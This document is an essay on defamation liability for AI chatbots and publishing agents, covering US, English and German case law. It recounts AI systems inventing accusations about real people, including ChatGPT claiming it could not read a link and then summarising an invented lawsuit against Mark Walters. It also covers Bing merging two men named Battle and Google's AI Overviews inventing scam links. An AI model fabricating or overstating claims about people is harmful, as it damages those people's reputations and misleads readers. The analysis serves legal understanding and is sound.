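"Reckless disregard" has a narrower meaning than extreme carelessness. In 1962 a Louisiana candidate named St. Amant went on television and read out a union member's answers to his questions. One answer falsely implied that a deputy sheriff, Herman Thompson, had taken money from the union's local president. St. Amant knew nothing about Thompson's activities. He relied on one man's affidavit, did not ask others at the union office, gave no thought to the damage, and wrongly believed he was not responsible for words he was only quoting. The state's highest court called this reckless.

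In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the plaintiff must show that the defendant "in fact entertained serious doubts as to the truth of his publication", not just that a reasonably prudent person would have investigated before publishing. Failing to investigate does not prove such doubts. St. Amant, the defendant, also had some grounds for trusting his source, whom he had known for eight months and who had sworn to his answers in front of reporters. He testified that he had verified other parts of the man's story.

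The Court admitted that its test might seem to reward ignorance and encourage irresponsible publishers not to ask questions. It accepted this drawback to protect free discussion of public affairs. But a publisher cannot win just by testifying that it believed the story. Judges and juries may disbelieve such testimony if the publisher invented the story, relied entirely on an unverified anonymous phone call, or made an allegation so improbable that only a reckless person would have spread it. They may also find recklessness when there were obvious reasons to doubt the source. Justice Abe Fortas dissented, arguing that St. Amant had a duty to check an accusation of crime, and that a good-faith check would have protected him even if it had failed to reveal the error.

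A newspaper in Hamilton, Ohio, also failed the majority's test. A week before a local election in 1983, the *Journal News* ran a front-page story in which Alice Thompson accused a candidate for judge, Daniel Connaughton, of "dirty tricks". She alleged that he had offered her and her sister jobs and a trip to Florida for helping with a bribery investigation. The paper supported his opponent. Everyone the paper asked who was in a position to know denied her story, but nobody on its staff spoke to the sister, the most important witness. The editorial director had a tape of an interview that Connaughton had recorded but did not listen to it. In *Harte-Hanks Communications, Inc. v. Connaughton* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an award of $200,000 because of evidence that the paper's staff had avoided finding out whether the story was true. An extreme departure from professional standards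 would not have been enough, nor would the paper's political motive.

A publisher who never thinks of checking can therefore be safer than one who starts checking, finds a problem and stops. This is awkward for anyone designing an agent, because an agent that looks for Quill's name in the licensing register, finds no entry and still calls her a licensed engineer leaves a record of the failed search that would not exist if it had never looked. An operator who considered only the actual-malice rule might conclude that verification is a legal risk.

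Skipping the search would be a mistake, because most people an agent writes about are private, and the omission is itself evidence of negligence. It is also hard to tell in advance who is a public figure. Somebody may be one for all purposes, like a famous politician, or only in relation to a dispute they have joined. A campaigner against a new road is probably a public figure in an article about the road and a private person in one about her divorce. Courts often take years to settle the point, so an agent shouldn't expect to settle it before posting.

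### Truth and public interest in England

In England, a publisher sued over a damaging statement has a defence under section 2 of the Defamation Act 2013 if it can prove that the statement is substantially true. The person suing does not have to prove it false. Suppose an agent's post accuses Quill of faking the load tests on a bridge, and she sues in London. She must show that the post has caused serious harm to her reputation or is likely to. To use the section 2 defence, the operator must then prove that she faked the tests, not just that the agent checked the claim carefully.

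Section 4 of the Act protects some publishers who cannot prove that a statement is true. The publisher must show that the statement was, or was part of, a statement on a matter of public interest, and that it reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest. Although this belief is about publication rather than truth, judges look closely at the publisher's inquiries when deciding whether the belief was reasonable.

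The defence replaced one that the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had created in *Reynolds v Times Newspapers* (1999). Albert Reynolds, a former Irish prime minister, had sued the *Sunday Times* over an article suggesting that he had misled his parliament. The British edition left out his own explanation, which counted heavily against the newspaper. One of the judges, Lord Nicholls, listed ten matters to consider:

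- the seriousness of the allegation
- the nature of the information, and how far it is of public concern
- the source, including whether it had direct knowledge, an axe to grind or a fee
- the steps taken to verify the information
- the status of the information, for example whether an official inquiry had already looked into it
- the urgency of the matter
- whether the publisher asked the subject for comment
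- whether the article included the gist of the subject's side
- the tone, since a newspaper can raise questions without stating allegations as fact
- the circumstances and timing of publication

In *Serafin v Malkiewicz* (2020), the UK Supreme Court warned judges not to treat the Reynolds factors as a checklist under the Defamation Act 2013. Individual factors can still help show whether a publisher's belief was reasonable. An agent could trace an allegation to its source, write to the subject and include the answer, keeping a record of each step.

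The operator may find it harder to prove the belief itself. If an agent composes and posts an accusation while its operator is asleep, nobody has considered whether publishing it is in the public interest. The operator might argue that it had approved the agent's procedures in advance, but it would bear the burden of proof, and it is uncertain whether such approval would satisfy section 4. The absence of a human reader can therefore hurt a defendant in England, where the defence depends on that belief, but help one in the United States, where a public figure who sues may find no person whose doubts can prove actual malice.

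English courts have not yet settled some more basic points. The lawyer Nataly Tedone wrote on the media-law blog Inforrm in July 2026 that identifying the publisher of an AI-generated statement, if there is one, is still one of the hardest questions in the area. She also doubts that a claimant could show serious harm if only one person read the output and did not believe it.

### Walters v. OpenAI

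On May 3, 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington State. Frederick Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board and edited the gun-rights website AmmoLand.com, had already received a press release about the suit when he pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT. ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then opened a new chat and pasted in only a link to the complaint.

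OpenAI describes the rest from the chat log. Within a second, ChatGPT correctly replied that it had no access to the internet and could not read documents. Riehl sent the link again with no other text, and ChatGPT summarized a lawsuit about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. When he asked again, it named the defendant as Mark Walters, a radio host who had been Riehl's friend for more than a decade. Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer. In response to further questions, ChatGPT produced the text of an entire complaint, *Gottlieb v. Walters*, in a case that does not exist.

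Riehl searched for news of the case and found none. The case number belonged to an unrelated suit. He phoned Alan Gottlieb, who headed the foundation and was supposedly suing Walters, and Gottlieb told him the story was invented. Riehl published nothing. The next day he and Walters entered the same prompts again and could not reproduce the error.

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted the company summary judgment, meaning she found no issue that needed a trial. The law firm Loeb & Loeb sets out her three grounds in its case summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C.*

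The first was that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. OpenAI's terms and the screen carried general warnings, and ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the link and that its knowledge ended before the lawsuit began. Riehl had also received fictional answers from it before, and he had the real complaint to compare with the summary.

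This may be the most contestable part of the ruling. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) quotes Riehl's testimony that the answers were "very convincing" and that he was at one point "clearly suspecting Mark Walters". On this account, Riehl did not know the story was false until he spoke to Gottlieb. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that Riehl had suspected for a time that ChatGPT was describing a different, real lawsuit against Walters, but argued that no reasonable user would have thought so. At summary judgment, a court is supposed to view the facts in the light most favourable to the party opposing the motion, in this case Walters. Riehl was a friend of Walters, sat on the foundation's board and had the real complaint, yet he needed a phone call to be sure, so a stranger might well have believed the answer.

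Cason's second ground was fault. Walters had offered no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used, or that OpenAI had fallen short of them. OpenAI's expert, Jules White, testified that the company led its industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not rebut him. Walters's lawyer argued instead that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up random falsehoods about people, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because every publisher knows it can make mistakes, and a developer would be liable for each one no matter what it had done to prevent them.

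A better-prepared plaintiff could have tried to fill the gap. Before the ruling, a New York University law clinic filed a brief supporting neither side (Musser, Wang and Karr, 2024, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*). It suggested borrowing from the law on dangerous products, so that the plaintiff would identify a reasonable alternative design that was feasible at the time and would have prevented the statement. For conduct after release, it proposed treating the developer like an employer who must supervise staff. The developer might, for instance, have to filter out a false claim about a particular person. In Riehl's chat, an expert could have examined why ChatGPT first declined to summarise a link it couldn't open and then produced a summary anyway, whether competing products had the same fault and how much a fix would have cost, but Cason had no such evidence.

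She also ruled that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights. By his own account, his programme drew 1.2 million people every 15 minutes. Walters objected that the relevant controversy was embezzlement at the foundation, which was not a controversy until ChatGPT generated one. He argued that a defendant should not be able to make someone a public figure by inventing a scandal about him. The objection has some merit, but it would not have saved his case because he had already failed to prove negligence. On actual malice, Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this output would probably be false.

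The third ground was damages. The law ordinarily presumes that an accusation of crime causes harm, but Walters rebutted that presumption by admitting he had suffered none. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, as Georgia law requires, and because he had not shown actual malice. OpenAI's lawyers also produced text messages in which he celebrated the "massive publicity" from the suit.

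Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thinks such a weak case can teach only a little. In his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, he takes it to mean that a developer is not automatically liable for every fabrication, and that serious efforts to reduce errors count against a finding of actual malice. He notes that if warnings like OpenAI's are enough to defeat a claim, suits of this kind have no future. He is uneasy about judging developers by industry practice, because OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the standard a court would apply to it, while smaller companies may struggle to meet that standard. Lawyers could also spend years arguing about what the industry is and what its standards are.

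### When readers believe the text

Almost every fact that helped OpenAI would be different for an agent that posts to a public website. Its readers see no warnings or contradictions and, unlike Riehl, have no original document to compare with the post. Thousands of people may read it, and if it accuses Quill of something, she may lose work. If she is a private person, she will not need to prove actual malice to recover for that loss.

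The defendant may also be different. Walters sued the company that built the model, and Cason compared it with other AI companies. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, approves of her ruling but contrasts the developer with a newspaper whose journalist copies a chatbot's false statement into an article. The newspaper would be more likely to lose, because relying on a tool known to be unreliable without checking its output is negligent and perhaps reckless. An operator that lets an agent write and publish articles is in much the same position as the newspaper, except that no journalist had the chance to catch the error.

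White's evidence about what is feasible would also carry less weight. He argued that a developer cannot check the accuracy of a chatbot's answers as it produces them, and that trying to would spoil the product's main attraction, new text within seconds. A chat user does want a quick answer, but nobody is waiting for an agent's blog post, so the agent can spend ten minutes consulting registers and court records before publishing it. An operator who claims that checking was impossible would have to explain why an agent that could search the web to write the post could not search it again to verify what it wrote.

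OpenAI argued in a footnote, relying on an earlier case about faulty software, that ChatGPT's erroneous output was not a publication under Georgia law. Cason did not need to decide that question. The argument would be much weaker for an article on an open website.

A Georgia trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, so they may reach different conclusions. Tedone expects the real test to come from cases with wider circulation, more reliance on the output and more serious harm.

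### Whose state of mind counts

Actual malice depends on what somebody knew or doubted. When a newspaper prints a false story, the plaintiff can question the reporter and the editor, but when a model generates one, there may be no person who knew of the statement before readers saw it, and the law does not treat the model as a person with doubts. The Court's remark in *St. Amant* about invented stories is also difficult to apply. A person who makes up a story knows that it is made up, so he cannot credibly claim to have believed it, but nobody at OpenAI made up the story about Walters.

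OpenAI argued that the plaintiff must identify specific individuals in the company who acted with actual malice. It cited *Sullivan*, where the Court wrote that the necessary state of mind must be "brought home" to the people responsible for the publication. The Court was explaining why articles in the newspaper's files did not prove that the staff who accepted the advertisement knew of its errors. OpenAI added that no employee had written or reviewed the output, or known about it until Walters sued. Walters answered that this rule would let a company release a machine that spreads lies and escape liability because no human was involved.

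Musser and colleagues agree with Walters that OpenAI read too much into a remark about newspaper staff. They argue that employees who choose a model's training data, decide which filters to install and respond to complaints can be effectively responsible for a statement that nobody reviewed. But they would still require awareness of a particular risk to the plaintiff, not just of the general risk that the model makes things up. Cason similarly looked for awareness that "the specific challenged output itself" was probably false. The Delaware judge in *Starbuck v. Google* would also look to the individuals responsible for the publication.

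An operator's general awareness that its agent makes errors fits poorly with the test. Suppose the operator's own testing shows that one in twenty of the agent's claims about people is false. If the agent publishes 1,000 such claims, about 50 will be false, and the operator can be practically certain of spreading falsehoods about somebody. Yet any single claim has a 95% chance of being true, so the operator is far from having the awareness of "probable falsity" that the Supreme Court requires. The rule was designed for one editor considering one story, and it does not obviously cover someone who knowingly accepts a steady rate of error across thousands of statements.

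The result changes if the error rate is high enough. In OpenAI's 2025 test, more than half of o4-mini's answers about people were false. An operator who knew that most of an agent's claims of some type were wrong, and kept letting it publish them unchecked, would have reason to think each new one was probably false. In practice this argument would help few plaintiffs, because only public figures have to prove actual malice to win, and models make fewer errors about famous people.

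An agent's logs raise a related difficulty. Suppose the log shows that a register search contradicted the agent's draft, and the agent published the draft anyway. A human reporter who did that would face a serious risk of liability. But if no employee saw the log, the operator could compare it to the old articles in the *Times*'s files, which contained information that nobody responsible for publication knew. A newspaper's archive, however, plays no part in deciding what to print, whereas the agent ran the search for this very post. A court could reasonably decide either way.

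Musser and colleagues describe two easier cases, in which they think a judge could infer actual malice. In one, a developer deliberately trains a model on a forum known for false stories about particular politicians, as a computer scientist did in 2022 with posts from the website 4chan. In the other, a developer receives credible notice that its model keeps repeating a specific falsehood and does nothing, although it could filter the falsehood out. They compare this second developer to the editor in *Harte-Hanks* who would not listen to the tape. OpenAI did filter out the false bribery story about the Australian mayor Brian Hood after he threatened to sue.

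After the Supreme Court sent Gertz's case back for a new trial, a jury found that the magazine had acted with actual malice after all, and in 1982 an appeals court upheld an award of $400,000. The editor had thought up the story line, given it to a writer with a known tendency to label people communists, and checked almost nothing. An operator does something similar when they tell an agent to write an exposé of a named politician, knowing that the model tends to supply whatever accusations the instructions call for. A court could examine the operator's state of mind, with the written instructions as evidence.

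Leaving out checks is probably not enough by itself to prove actual malice, since *St. Amant* protects a publisher who did not investigate and had no particular reason to doubt the story. It could still help to prove malice alongside other evidence, such as a test report that a manager read and ignored, or a decision to switch off a verification step because it kept blocking posts. Negligence raises fewer of these problems because a court can compare the operator's conduct with that of a careful operator without deciding what anyone believed. An operator whose agent could publish accusations against private people, with no step for checking them, would compare badly.

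## Whether warnings, attribution or cautious wording can replace checking

Warnings, attribution and cautious wording can replace checking in fewer situations than an operator might hope. An operator may turn to them because checking takes time and sometimes money. A website can carry a notice that AI makes mistakes, and an agent can credit an accusation to whoever made it or soften it with "reportedly" or "in my opinion". These measures can change what a sentence means, and occasionally they give its publisher a defence.

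### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

General warnings were part of the reason that OpenAI won *Walters*. Google made a related argument in Germany in 2026 and lost.

On January 20, 2026, somebody searched Google for Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a Munich publishing house, together with *Betrugsmasche* (German for "scam"), a word Google's autocomplete suggests after the shop's name. The AI Overview above the results began with "Yes" and described Verlagshaus24 as known for dubious business practices. It listed subscription traps, demands for money already paid, unanswered letters and frequent name changes, and advised readers not to pay unjustified bills. A search six days later produced another "Yes", and that answer described unexpected invoices for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls.

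Two Google AI Overviews confused a publishing house and its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the GeraMond name, with other firms. Both overviews cited as their first source a law firm's warning about a different business, and the warning didn't mention either publisher. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the German publishers' and booksellers' association supplied an affidavit that the two companies had no connection with the firms in the overviews.

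The publishers asked for a preliminary injunction, a fast-track order against repeating the claims, and got most of it on May 28. Google mainly argued that it only displayed other people's information. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had decided in 2018 that a search engine need not check pages before listing them and must act only when someone points out an obvious violation. Munich Regional Court I (2026) held that this rule did not apply, because an overview is Google's own statement.

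The judges gave several reasons. The overviews reworded and restructured the search results, starting with a "Yes" that went beyond presenting links. Above all, they contained claims that were on none of the linked pages, including the connection with the other firms. Google had introduced the system and alone had influence over its algorithms. It could also compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting anyone who wrote them. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, the publishers might have had no remedy, since they could not sue the websites for a claim no website had made.

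Google's lawyers replied that users could follow the links, and that people know not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The judges accepted that this might be true, but held that a publisher usually remains liable for a statement even if further research would disprove it. German courts already apply this reasoning to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. If a headline makes a complete statement, a correction inside the paper does not remove liability for it. The judges added that overviews would be much less useful if users had to check every link. An operator who publishes an agent's profiles of engineers has the same problem, because it wants clients to rely on the profiles but would have to argue in court that sensible clients wouldn't rely on them.

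The judges did not have to decide what a prominent warning beside the claim would have achieved, because they found no hint in the overviews that the content might be unreliable. An early report by PPC Land describes the case as a ruling that a disclaimer was not enough, but the argument recorded in the judgment concerned the links and what users generally know about AI. German law also allows this kind of injunction without proof of fault, so the decision gives little guidance on when Google would owe damages.

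The order forbids Google to repeat the listed claims about the publishers. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention for the company's managers. Google must also pay 80% of the costs. It had argued that the disputed text no longer appeared, but the judges thought the algorithms might produce it again. The judges refused two of the publishers' requests. One concerned a claim that the publishers worked with a debt-collection agency, which the judges did not consider damaging enough to make Google prove it. The other concerned a claim that the publishers sold subscriptions in a dubious way. The judges found that claim in neither overview, though the official German text, LG München I (2026), includes a copy of the first overview that ends with almost exactly those words.

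Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not final in mid-June, as Connor (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. In September 2025 another German court, in Frankfurt, accepted that Google could in principle be liable for an incorrect overview, but dismissed the surgeons' case because the overview was not false. Days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court decided a dispute over AI-generated content about imitation perfumes. In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the law firm Grünecker discusses the Munich and Berlin decisions together as part of an emerging debate.

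### Google's disclaimer argument in Keene

James Keene's American lawsuit concerns disclaimers more directly. His original complaint was about Google overviews from May 2025 that described him as serving a life sentence. According to the legal news service Mealey's, in *Google* (2026), Google told the federal judge in Chicago in January 2026 that ordinary users would not believe its overviews conveyed facts, because of the accompanying disclaimers. Bot Mutiny reports that Google cited a notice that AI "may include mistakes" and described the overviews as starting points for research.

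Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September. According to Bot Mutiny, he found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all. Judges do not resolve factual disputes when they rule on a motion to dismiss, so Durkin did not have to decide whether a visible disclaimer would defeat the claim. Google can presumably raise the argument again when there is evidence of what users saw. Keene must also prove actual malice, because the judge has treated him as a limited public figure.

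The amended complaint of October 14 adds newer statements, including that Keene was a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin", and that he was sentenced in 1996 for a "marijuana and weapons conspiracy". Keene says he never sold guns, never faced a weapons charge and was not a kingpin. Google had not answered the amended complaint by mid-October.

A disclaimer would probably protect readers even less from these statements than from the one about the life sentence. A reader who is surprised to learn that a television producer is in prison for three murders may look it up. But Keene's character in *Black Bird* starts out in prison for dealing drugs, so few readers would find the word "gun" odd, and a quick search would turn up plenty that seemed to fit. General warnings depend on readers noticing errors, and readers are worst at noticing errors that are close to the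 truth.

Suppose an agent publishes profiles of engineers, each with the footer "Some information may be wrong." A reader of Marta Quill's profile can't tell from the footer whether the claim that she lost her licence is wrong. If most claims on the site are true, a sensible reader will believe this one too. A search engine or another agent may also quote the claim without the footer.

### The repetition rule

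Attribution looks more promising than a warning because it can make a sentence literally true. If a forum user has accused Quill of faking load tests, "According to a forum user, Quill faked the load tests" is an accurate report of the accusation.

Attribution usually does not help in defamation law. Under the *repetition rule*, a person who repeats a defamatory statement is liable as if they had made it themselves. In *Lewis v Daily Telegraph* (1964), the English judge Lord Devlin explained that a publisher can't escape liability by putting "I have been told that" in front of a libel and then proving that somebody did tell him. The operator defending the sentence about Quill would therefore have to prove that she faked the tests, not just that the forum post exists. The candidate in *St. Amant* mistakenly thought that attribution was enough.

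The argument for the rule is that a rumour harms its subject however many people have passed it on. Without the rule, each of them could blame the person before, and the originator may be anonymous or have no money. Readers who see an accusation on a respectable website may also assume that somebody there found it credible. The rule may still seem harsh to someone who honestly reports what others are saying.

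Attribution still has some legal value in the United States, because the plaintiff normally has to prove fault as well as falsity. A publisher who names a reliable source and had good reason to trust it may not have been negligent. This defence depends on the quality of the source, so the agent has to assess that quality before publishing. Anonymous posts and customer reviews are weak sources. Google told the Munich judges that some of its overview's claims came from complaints on review sites. LG München I (2026) answered that a few reviews by unknown users did not show that the claims were true, and that Google had not shown that anyone, or its AI, had checked them. Google also could not treat the claims as other people's words, because the overview had reformulated them.

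A few exceptions let a publisher report an accusation without endorsing or checking it. Under England's public-interest defence, the court must ignore a publisher's failure to verify allegations if the publisher gave an accurate and impartial account of a dispute to which the subject is a party. Some American courts recognise a similar privilege, *neutral reportage*, which began with a 1977 case about a newspaper report that a conservation society had accused scientists of being paid to lie. Many American courts have rejected or never adopted it. An agent that picks one side's quotations, or sharpens them, would lose the protection in either country.

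### Fair reports of official proceedings

The most useful exception is the *fair-report privilege*, which protects a fair and accurate report of an official proceeding, even if the report contains a defamatory statement that the publisher could not prove. It covers reports on courts, legislatures and government agencies because citizens need to know what these bodies do, including when someone in a courtroom makes an accusation that turns out to be false.

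The details vary by state in America and by type of proceeding in England, but some requirements are common. The report has to make clear that it is describing an official document or proceeding. It can summarise, but it can't leave out so much that a reader gets a worse impression of someone than the full record would give. A newspaper that reports the prosecution's opening speech and never mentions the acquittal may have trouble calling its coverage fair. Some American states protect reports of a civil complaint as soon as the plaintiff files it, while others wait until a judge has taken some action. Courts have also refused the privilege to publishers who had not relied on the official record and found it only later.

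Agents often learn about a lawsuit from a news article or another AI system's summary. If that source misdescribes the case, the agent's report will be wrong too, and it may not count as a report of the official record. To rely on the privilege for reporting on official records, an agent should open the judgment or the complaint and keep a copy.

The privilege also covers only what happened in the proceeding and the people involved in it. The Centre for Media Transition at UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, describes a 2025 newspaper story about an old child-murder case in which a suspect had been identified under parliamentary privilege. The newspaper credited the story's illustrator as usual, and Google's AI summaries then identified the illustrator as the alleged murderer. Google quickly corrected the error. Nobody in parliament had accused the illustrator, so the summaries were not repeating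 an accusation from the record.

### What the record supports in Grybniak's case

Sergii Grybniak's lawsuits against Google and X concern a subtler error. He says that the AI systems overstated a real legal case against him, not that they invented one. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that this is a common complaint in libel suits against newspapers.

The case began when the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments, sued Grybniak and his company Opporty. The SEC alleged that they had raised about $600,000 from nearly 200 investors by selling crypto assets called OPP Tokens without registering the offering. It also alleged that they had committed fraud by exaggerating the number of users of their online marketplace, misrepresenting a partnership with a large software company, and falsely calling the offering "100% SEC compliant".

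A federal judge granted the SEC summary judgment on registration, finding that the two defendants had conducted an unregistered offering without a valid exemption. The judge rejected their defences that they had relied on lawyers and lacked fair notice of how the law applied, but left the fraud allegations open because the parties genuinely disputed the facts about every category of alleged misrepresentation. The parties then settled, and Grybniak agreed to a final judgment with a $100,000 penalty, an injunction and other restrictions, without admitting or denying the allegations.

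Each of these events supports a different verb:

| What happened | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| The SEC filed a complaint | The SEC *accused* Grybniak of fraud | Grybniak *committed* fraud |
| The judge granted summary judgment on registration | A court *found* that he sold tokens in an unregistered offering | A court *found* that he defrauded investors |
| The judge did not resolve the fraud allegations | The court *left open* whether he committed fraud | The court *cleared* him of fraud |
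| He consented to a final judgment | He *agreed* to a $100,000 penalty without admitting or denying the allegations | He *admitted* fraud, or a jury *convicted* him |

One of the AI outputs that Grybniak complains about said he was "legally held responsible for making material misrepresentations and engaging in deceptive conduct". Another, from X's chatbot Grok, cited both the SEC and a federal court ruling for the claim that he had committed securities fraud. Volokh thinks the attribution to the SEC is fair but the one to the court seems wrong. There was a federal court ruling, so a checker who asked only whether one existed would have missed the apparent error, which was in what Grok said the judge had decided.

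Grybniak's description of the record also needs checking. He says the case ended exclusively under "non-fraud/negligence provisions". The injunction covers two parts of section 17(a) of the Securities Act, and a person can violate either through negligence, without intending to deceive anyone. But the SEC calls section 17(a) an antifraud provision, and one of the two parts concerns obtaining money through untrue statements. An agent that copied "non-fraud" from his complaint would be presenting one side's description as fact.

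American law allows small inaccuracies if the gist of a statement is true, so the defendants could reasonably argue that a reader who learns of the fraud allegations, the penalty and the injunction will think little better of Grybniak than one who reads that a court found fraud. That argument seems weaker for the output about a court ruling, because readers give a judge's finding far more weight than a regulator's accusation. The suits were new in June 2026, so it is too early to say which view will prevail.

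### Opinions and hedges

Writers who want to make an accusation without fully committing to it often present it as an opinion. The leading American case on this practice began with a fight at a high-school wrestling match in Ohio in 1974. The state's athletic association put the Maple Heights team on probation, but a judge overturned the punishment after the team's coach, Michael Milkovich, testified in court. A sports columnist then wrote that anyone who had attended the match "knows in his heart" that Milkovich had lied under oath.

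An Ohio court dismissed Milkovich's suit because it considered the column opinion. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. The justices held that the Constitution does not create a separate exemption for everything a writer labels as opinion. The test is whether the words state or imply a fact that evidence could prove false. Evidence could show whether Milkovich had lied, because one could compare what he told the association with what he told the judge.

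The Court used the example "In my opinion Jones is a liar", which implies that the speaker knows Jones said something untrue. It can hurt Jones as much as "Jones is a liar". Stating the facts behind an opinion does not always help, because they may be wrong or incomplete. The Court contrasted this with the opinion that a mayor shows "abysmal ignorance" by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin, which contains no accusation that anyone could disprove.

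Justice William Brennan agreed with most of this but dissented from the result. He thought the columnist had shown readers which parts he knew and where he began guessing, so they would take the charge of lying as conjecture. He and the majority disagreed about how readers would understand one column, which shows how hard the line is to predict. The dissent also suggests that the safest way to express an opinion is to give the true facts first and keep the inference visibly separate. For example, "Two of Quill's bridges failed inspection last year, and we think the council should hire someone else" gives readers the fact and lets them disagree with the opinion.

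The Munich judges reached a similar position, although they classified the claim that Verlagshaus24 was known for dubious practices as an opinion, and under German law opinions do not have to be reasonable. They banned it anyway because it rested on a false connection with other firms. They also gave Google's interest in free expression less weight, because an algorithm had generated the opinion and it did not express any person's conviction. An agent therefore has a good reason not to write "in my opinion" about somebody, since a reader will assume that a person formed the view when perhaps nobody did.

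Hedging did not prevent the injunction against the overviews either. One overview's heading referred to the "alleged" scam, and the other claimed only that there were "indications" of scams. The injunction forbids Google to claim even that there are indications. "Reportedly" is worse than a named source in one respect, because it repeats an accusation without telling readers who made it. A model may also produce the word because it is common in similar news stories, even if nobody reported the claim.

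Questions are sometimes legally safer. In 2015 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected a defamation claim over a magazine article that asked whether the sons of the Palestinian president were growing rich from their father's system. The judges held that a question generally does not assert a fact. But a question can still imply an answer. If an agent asks "Did Marta Quill fake the load tests?", readers are likely to wonder why it is asking.

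### Keeping a claim within its evidence

Careful wording is most useful when it narrows the claim. The newspapers in *Lewis* had reported that police were investigating a company and its chairman, who argued that the reports implied they were guilty of fraud. The House of Lords disagreed, because an ordinary reader knows that the police sometimes investigate innocent people. Since the newspapers had not alleged fraud, they did not need to prove it.

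English courts have since sorted accusations into three levels: that somebody did something, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect them, or only that there are grounds to investigate. A publisher who relies on truth as a defence has to prove whichever meaning the text conveys. The lower levels need less proof, but still some. To show reasonable grounds for suspicion, a publisher normally has to point to something the subject did, because other people's suspicions are not enough.

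An agent should look at the evidence before choosing a verb. Suppose its only evidence about the load tests is a complaint that a former client filed with the engineering board in March. The agent can write "In a March complaint to the board, a former client accused Quill of faking load tests." The complaint is not enough to support "Quill faked the load tests". It doesn't support "The board is investigating Quill" either, since a board can receive a complaint without opening an investigation.

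Even this sentence may not be ready to publish. The agent has to confirm that the complaint is about this Marta Quill, and the operator needs to know whether the local fair-report privilege covers complaints to a professional board. If it doesn't, the repetition rule applies and the operator may have to defend the accusation itself. The agent also has to look for a later outcome, because if the board dismissed the complaint in June, leaving that out would mislead readers.

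## Checking identity, qualifications and affiliations

Before an agent reports that the engineering board received a complaint about Marta Quill, it has to establish that the complaint is about the same person as its article. Licences, degrees, convictions and company directorships need the same check, because a record can be authentic, up to date and correctly quoted but belong to someone else.

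### Battle v. Microsoft

Jeffery Battle is a US Air Force veteran in Maryland who teaches part-time at an aeronautical university and runs a business as "The Aerospace Professor". In the spring of 2023, while promoting his autobiography, he found that Microsoft's Bing confused him with a convicted terrorist. Browning (2026), in a law review article on defamation by chatbots, quotes in full the paragraph Bing gave in response to searches for his name. It began with his company, military service and degrees, then continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". The man sentenced, for seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States, was Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had tried to join the Taliban shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

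Nearly everything in the paragraph was true of one man or the other. The damage came from the word "However", which implied that both halves were about the same person. Eugene Volokh ran the search himself for The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements* and got the same result. He knew of no other website that connected the two men, and he doubted that Microsoft could rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people write, because Bing had added the connection itself.

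The paragraph linked to a Wikipedia page about the convicted man, which was a warning sign. The men also spell their first names differently, and only the convicted one has the middle name Leon. Either difference should have prompted a search for something more decisive, such as a birth date.

Battle alleges that he reported the error many times. He received a case number and some generic acknowledgements. The text disappeared at times but came back at other web addresses. His lawyer sent Microsoft a formal demand on June 23, 2023. Two weeks later Battle sued for $25 million, representing himself.

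No judge has decided whether the paragraph was libellous. Battle had opened a Microsoft account in December 2003, and the company's terms of service require private arbitration of disputes about its products. According to *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2024), he also clicked to accept updated terms in October 2023, three months after he sued. The judge ordered arbitration and paused the lawsuit. When Haynes Boone later checked the docket, it didn't show whether the arbitration had finished. An operator should not count on arbitration to keep a similar claim out of court, because most people an agent writes about have never agreed to the operator's terms.

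Photographs need the same check as names. In the 1990s the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette* accurately reported the indictment of a lawyer named Eugene Fitzhugh but printed a picture of J. Michael Fitzhugh, another Arkansas lawyer. Browning recounts that the state's supreme court upheld a negligence verdict against the newspaper.

### How much a matching birth date proves

Suppose 200 adults in a state share a name and one of them has a conviction. An agent writing about one of the 200 finds the court record. If the conviction is equally likely to belong to any of them, the probability that it belongs to the agent's subject is 0.5%.

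Now suppose the record gives a birth year that matches the subject's. The match was certain if the record is the subject's, but is a coincidence if it belongs to one of the other 199. If adults are spread evenly over 60 birth years, about 199/60 ≈ 3.3 of the others were born in the same year as the subject. The subject is therefore one of roughly 4.3 candidates, so the probability that the record is the subject's rises to 1/4.3, or about 23%, and it still probably belongs to someone else.

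A full birth date is far more useful. There are 60 × 365 = 21,900 possible dates, so an average of 0.009 other people with the name share the subject's date. The probability becomes 1/1.009, about 99%. In general, if *N* people share a name and the matching detail has *k* equally common values, the probability is *k*/(*k* + *N* − 1).

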